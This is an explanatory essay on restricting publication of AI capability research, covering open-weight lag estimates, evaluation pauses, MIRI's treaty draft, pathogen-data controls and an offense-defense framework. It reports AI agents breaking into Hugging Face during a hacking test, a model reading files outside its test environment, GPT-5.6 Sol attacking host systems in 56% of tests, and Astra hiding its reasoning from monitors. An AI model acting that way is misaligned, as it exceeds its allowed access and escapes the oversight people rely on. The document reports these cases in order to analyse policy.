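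The refusals probably didn't delay Hugging Face much, since it completed in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on its own computers also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data in-house. But the company could switch only because somebody had released a capable model without such limits. Other defenders also met high refusal rates, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), although complaints alone don't show how much work was lost.

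Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can help prevent millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Henry Papadatos, who considers this overstated. He thinks developers should not release dangerous capabilities openly, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both could be right about different users, since many hospitals lack the expertise that let Hugging Face run its own model within hours.

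### How long the head start lasts

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models gives a rough idea of how long a capability stays restricted once a leading developer has it. Since January 2026 that lag has averaged four months, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives a lag in hacking skills of four to seven months for two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag through most of 2025 was six to ten months.

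In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that a newer model, GLM-5.3, lagged by six to seven months in cyber ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the programmer yaroslavvb (2026), used a different index of general ability.

| Source | Published | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
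| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | General capability, GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short cyber tasks, two models | 4–5 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber capability, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI later used different tests from AISI's, so the difference between their results does not show that the gap is growing. AISI's headline range also fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. On a long simulated attack, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which was not the best closed model at the time.

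Public tests may make open-weight models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could arise if the outside companies that run open-weight models for private tests run them badly. AISI thinks its own method slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not try to get the best performance out of them.

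A lag in months also does not measure how much more capable the newest closed models are. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps of a 32-step simulated attack, then stalled. Mythos Preview had already completed all 32. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, open-weight developers may need longer than the average lag to catch up.

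An open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026 if it followed the announcement by four to seven months. AISI warned against making this prediction because it did not know whether open-weight developers could repeat the jump. Epoch AI's October estimate puts GLM-5.3 roughly level with the closed models of early spring, so it is unclear whether GLM-5.3 had matched Mythos Preview.

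The lag is an even weaker measure of what withholding achieves. Open-weight developers need time to train a model even when the leading companies publish everything, so part of the delay would exist anyway. They can also learn from a closed model's answers, and its developer might limit this without hiding anything from ordinary users. Another closed model with similar abilities may also appear before an open-weight one does. AISI found an unusually large jump in cyber ability in GPT-5.5 too, which OpenAI released the same month as Mythos Preview.

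The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders can repair flaws. Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and defenders fix 1,000 a month (both figures are invented). A four-month lead lets them fix 4,000, and a seven-month lead lets them fix 7,000, which still leaves 3,000 open. Adding people to check and install patches might then help more than another month of secrecy.

Security fixes can help attackers before the lead is over. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes in the browser's code but had not yet sent them to users. An attacker with a weaker open-weight model can therefore exploit flaws that a restricted model found. For open-source software, the delay between publishing a fix and installing it now matters as much as who has the most capable model.

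Cost matters too, because an attacker can try a cheap model many times. AISI estimated that one long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the Anthropic models it used for comparison.

### When a pause stops safety tests

Holding back AI work can also stop the tests that show whether a model is safe. Anthropic suspended external cyber evaluations from July 2026. In September, OpenAI paused work on its most capable models, including both training and evaluation.

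The companies had reason to be careful, because evaluations themselves had become dangerous. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cyber evaluations.

The harm from a halt in testing depends on what else continues. If training and release also stop, fewer new dangers can build up unnoticed, although people still use the older models. If a company keeps releasing models but suspends outside tests, the public has to rely more on what the company says about its models. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations for its September models itself, but some outside testing continued. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how far the new model could speed up AI research, and one outside tester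 saw the model exploit a flaw to read files outside its test environment.

A pause can also give a company time to build better tests. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training for two weeks and improved the isolation of its systems. It also used ExploitGym's hardest tasks to check whether a model would attack the surrounding computers instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

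That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the test itself, and in a simulation, and Android Central reported that Astra can hide its reasoning from internal monitors. Independent evaluators could check whether the result holds elsewhere, but a pause that covers all evaluation would delay their work too. The 2014 pause on virus experiments allowed exemptions for urgent work, and a similar exemption for tests on isolated computers could reduce the delay.

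## Proposals to restrict publication of AI capability research

AI developers decide for themselves what to withhold, and they can change their minds at any time. Several recent proposals would instead have governments set limits on AI capability research, meaning work that makes AI systems able to do more or shows what they can do. Most of these proposals target training, computer chips or data, and limit publication only where it would undermine those controls.

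### A treaty against some kinds of AI research

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its governance team wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people know how to make it safe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, and the halt could last for decades. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also called for a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

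The 2025 draft would prohibit training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for training that uses more than 10²². Owners would have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The draft would also restrict research on methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for training on scattered computers that inspectors do not monitor, and better AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Countries could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted unless it advanced general abilities.

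The research limits exist because better methods would make the training limit useless. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the computing needed to reach a given ability after t years is:

C(t) = C(0) / gᵗ

Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed to train a given model falls by a factor of g = 3 each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Anyone could then train it without approval in about a week, on 16 unmonitored chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. At 60, the same hundredfold reduction would take less than 14 months.

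Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, governments would enforce limits on research by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, others could respond with sanctions, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, military strikes. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and they acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

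### Limits on biological data

Other proposals are much narrower. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sorts biological data into five levels and proposes controlling some new data on viruses before AI developers can train models on it.

| Level | Data | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority | None |
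| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or fungi | Managed access, with records of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics survive, or cross between species | Accredited users |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread better, cause worse disease or evade immunity | Screening in advance |

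At the top two levels, scientists would run their programs inside a secure computing system and take out only results that someone had checked. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside too.

The plan is meant to avoid several problems with earlier rules. It covers private laboratories, which the recombinant DNA guidelines did not. Scientists would get decisions by a guaranteed deadline and could appeal, unlike wartime inventors under secrecy orders. The controls would lift for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, so they would not slow the response. But secure systems are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues think small laboratories would need public money to use them. They also expect the plan to fail in the long run unless every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules.

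Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits a model's abilities. The developers of ESM3, a model of proteins, and Evo 2, a model of genomes, left viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But when some of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, it improved at those tasks. Leaving data out therefore does little if anyone can download it and train the model on it later, which is the reason for controlling access to the data itself.

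Even perfect control of the data might not be enough. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that testers got ESM3 to reconstruct known hazardous proteins in a large fraction of attempts, although its developers had removed such sequences from its training data. The plan also covers only new data, so data that is already public would stay public.

*BioTIER* (2026), a newer proposal, would set restrictions by topic. Developers would exclude a very narrow set of the most dangerous topics from training data, and their public models would refuse questions about them. Legitimate scientists could use restricted models for a wider set of topics, including general methods of engineering viruses. Neither biological proposal would stop anyone from publishing a new AI method.

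### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", in which AI systems do AI research. According to Willison (2026), it had 1,324 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

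Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories of an open letter want tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, stresses that they did not ask for a change of pace now. The letter also does not request a publication ban. Governments might later use the tools to enforce limits on research, but someone could sign the letter and oppose those limits.

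Some supporters of pacing also accept open models. Willison notes that Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open weights. The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, reported that nearly every major technology company had signed a letter days earlier defending open-source AI.

### Why publication might be dangerous

Publishing a method is irreversible, but a government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. Barnett classes continued progress in AI methods as almost impossible to reverse, while a country that refuses inspections can later agree to them. He notes that leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing ways to train models on computers in different places. Each such improvement makes a future limit on training harder to enforce, even if no government wants one today.

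Publication also helps every competitor at once. In a race to build advanced AI, a developer that is a year ahead of its rivals and needs six months for safety work can do that work and still finish first. If published methods cut its lead to three months, it must skip some of the safety work or lose the race. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) thought that openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, could have this effect.

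He expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term, and thought that openness about safety measures and goals would probably be good in the long term too. His view of other kinds of openness depends partly on whose welfare counts. Faster progress could bring cures and wealth to people alive now, but someone who cares equally about all future generations has more reason to accept a delay that reduces the risk of a permanent catastrophe.

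Slower progress would also give everyone else time to prepare. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said that developers might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden" around new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the prisoner's dilemma of the title, each company would prefer that all of them slow down, but loses if it slows down alone. A company that stops publishing faces a milder form of this problem, because it gives up credit and outside help but keeps its methods from rivals.

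### What secrecy would cost

Opponents reply that secrecy would hinder the safety work it is meant to protect, because researchers outside the companies can test only what they can obtain. For example, the experiment that restored Evo 2's abilities with viruses was possible because anyone could download the model.

Even research on how to enforce AI limits relies on published methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an earlier study by Barnett of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Around half of these innovations took less computing capacity to develop than eight H100 chips provide. Both developers had published papers about their models. By contrast, Scher and colleagues could confidently estimate training compute for only some of the models they charted, because public data were lacking. If more companies hide their methods, governments will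 have less information when they set a limit.

One reply is that companies could report to inspectors what they no longer publish. Barnett recommends mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and hardware, protection for whistleblowers, and possibly outside audits. These measures would meet many of a regulator's needs but would do less for outside scientists, who often find problems that nobody asked them to look for.

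Secrecy could also concentrate power. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) wrote that many people justifiably fear concentrating the power to create general AI and determine its values. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. Their answer is reasonable if the treaty stops the research everywhere, but it does not support limiting publication alone, because the leading companies would then continue their research with less scrutiny and better-protected methods.

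Scher warns that governments enforcing such restrictions could misuse tools for monitoring researchers to repress opponents or suppress legitimate research. Well-meaning officials could also hinder research they don't mean to restrict by drawing the line badly. The line is hard to draw because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more capable.

Finally, the research could move to other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and they conclude that a halt must be global. An opponent can accept the estimate but conclude that a national ban would achieve little, since a global one is unlikely. Barnett adds that researchers could relocate to countries that refuse to cooperate. Supporters can reply that researchers would still need chips,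 which are harder to move unnoticed than people.

Barnett and Scher both work at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so these works are not independent of one another. But the two researchers are open about the weaknesses of their plan, and they raised several of the objections above.

### Shevlane and Dafoe's framework

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a framework for thinking through whether to publish a particular result, which general arguments about openness cannot settle. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2, when AI researchers often borrowed arguments from computer security, for instance that attackers would find a method anyway and that defenders need to study it. Researchers can use the framework to consider when those arguments hold.

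"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) begins with whether attackers would get the knowledge without the publication, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. Someone else might also publish it, but Shevlane and Dafoe tell researchers to ignore that possibility and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise every researcher could publish on the grounds that somebody else will. This is good advice for a field that can agree on a norm, but a single government cannot decide for the whole field, so it has to consider what foreign researchers will publish.

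Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they understand it, how much else they need, and whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by studying a detector to evade it.

Publication therefore helps people of middling ability most. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that anyone able to discover a method could also use it.

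| Possible attackers | Could use the published method | Would discover it anyway | Gain from publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Organised criminals | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Well-funded states | 100% | 90% | 10% |

Who benefits from published research depends on what the researcher releases. A paper that explains a principle mostly helps skilled groups that would have fallen just short of finding it themselves. Code helps less skilled people, and model weights help those who cannot afford to train a model. A researcher can therefore release some of these and withhold others.

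Under the framework, defenders gain little from publication if they would have made the discovery themselves, or if the danger was already obvious. They gain more if publication leads many people to work on a solution, but only if a solution exists and reaches the people at risk.

Software flaws are usually easy to fix, because makers can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Flaws in locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Defensive uses are even harder to find in nuclear engineering, since a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build better protection against nuclear weapons.

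Shevlane and Dafoe thought that AI often resembled locks more than software. For example, criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The attack worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Automatic detectors might help, but they could require monitoring calls and could flag ordinary conversations. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases.

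"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) covers only effects on security. A publication that slightly helps attackers could still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits. The paper's examples also date from before AI could find serious software flaws in large numbers. The paper warns against applying arguments from computer security to AI research, but those arguments apply more directly when AI is used to find software flaws.

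### Two methods tested

Suppose one researcher discovers how to make AI much better at finding software flaws, and another discovers how to train general-purpose AI with a tenth of the computing power. The table applies the framework to both discoveries. For the training discovery, "attackers" includes careless developers, because Shevlane and Dafoe suggest extending the framework to unintended harm.

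| Question | Finding software flaws | Cheaper training |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Some states probably would, but most criminals would not | Leading companies might, but smaller developers less often |
| Could they use it? | Easily, if the code is public | Yes, if they have enough chips |
| Does it help defenders? | Yes, they can check their own software | Somewhat, because outside safety researchers can train more models |
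| Does a fix exist? | Yes, a patch for each flaw | No, regulators can only tighten the training limit |
| Does the fix spread? | Quickly for some software, slowly for the rest | Only if every important country adopts it |

The method for finding software flaws seems worth publishing after a delay. The researcher could first give it to maintainers of widely used software. The limited releases of 2026 followed the same logic. The case for delay is stronger for the method than for a single flaw, because people can keep using the method to find new flaws after one is patched. Permanent secrecy would be hard to defend, because attackers might discover the method anyway and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed models by only a few months.

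The case for publication is weaker for methods that reduce the compute needed for training, because defenders have no equivalent of a patch. The MIRI draft would limit training runs to 10²⁴ operations, which 16 H100s would need about two years to perform. With a method that cut the required compute tenfold, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about 73 days. Regulators would have to lower the limit to 10²³ operations and look for smaller groups of chips. They would at least learn of the need for these changes if the method were published, but might learn too late if a company used it in secret.

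This result depends on how dangerous the cheaper models are. If a model trained with 10²⁴ operations is harmless, making it cheaper to train adds little risk, and the benefits to science and business could easily justify publication. Someone who expects such models to help build superintelligence would conclude from the same table that publication is not justified.

Secrecy slows competitors, but the company that made the discovery can still use the method to build a more powerful model. Whether this makes the world safer depends on whether the company uses its longer lead for safety work, as in Bostrom's race, or to get further ahead. Banning the research itself would avoid this problem but would be much harder to enforce.

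### What carries over from the historical cases

Cryptography and recombinant DNA research were small fields when their researchers accepted voluntary limits, but AI research is much larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. An informal agreement among people who know each other could not cover them all, though an agreement among the leading companies might cover most of the expensive work.

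Even that advantage may not last. If AI systems can do the research, a secret project will need chips but few experts, and Scher points out that copying an AI system is far easier than recruiting a scientist. Limits that rely on tracking people would then be much less effective.

Restrictions work better on research that requires rare materials. The rules on dangerous pathogens, for example, do more to protect against smallpox than against anthrax, which occurs naturally. Training an advanced AI model also depends on scarce materials, since it may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all the best ones. Developing new methods is harder to restrict because many of them need only a handful of chips.

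Scher reports that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in larger ones, so a secret group would eventually need more chips to test its methods and would become easier to detect. Controlling chips could therefore slow research on methods without stopping it.

Large AI data centres are harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was, because they use as much electricity as a small city and show up on satellite images. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find 100,000 chips in one place but would struggle to find fewer than 100.

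Scher lists 28 ways to check whether countries obey limits on AI research, and considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. The Soviet case supports this, because defectors exposed the programme. Review before publication ranks eighth of the 12 measures for monitoring known organisations. It could catch honest mistakes, but nobody running a secret project would submit a paper for review. Open publication can help inspectors, because some rule-breakers may publish their results.

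Scher guesses that criminal penalties would reduce work on advanced AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. In the earlier ledger, s, the share of work that continues, would then be between 0.01 and 0.1. The ban would increase total harm only if the remaining work were 10 to 100 times as dangerous as the original. Secret work on superintelligence might be that dangerous if one hidden project could cause most of the harm, as with mirror bacteria. Scher calls the estimate speculative, and it assumes an enforced international agreement. A national limit on publication would probably leave s much higher.

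A dangerous AI model is harder to deal with than a software flaw because people can copy its weights and, according to Barnett, nobody can yet verify that every copy has been deleted. As with mirror bacteria, this favours acting before anyone creates one, even though the evidence will be weaker then.

But a mistaken restriction can be hard to repair too. Private money and foreign partners helped American stem-cell research recover. The MIRI draft is meant to cut off such support, and could do so for decades. A milder limit on publication would leave that support available, but it would probably have the same effects Gross found for wartime patent secrecy, which worked but also reduced follow-on invention. In AI, much of that loss would fall on universities and small companies, which have the fewest other ways to learn what the leading developers know.
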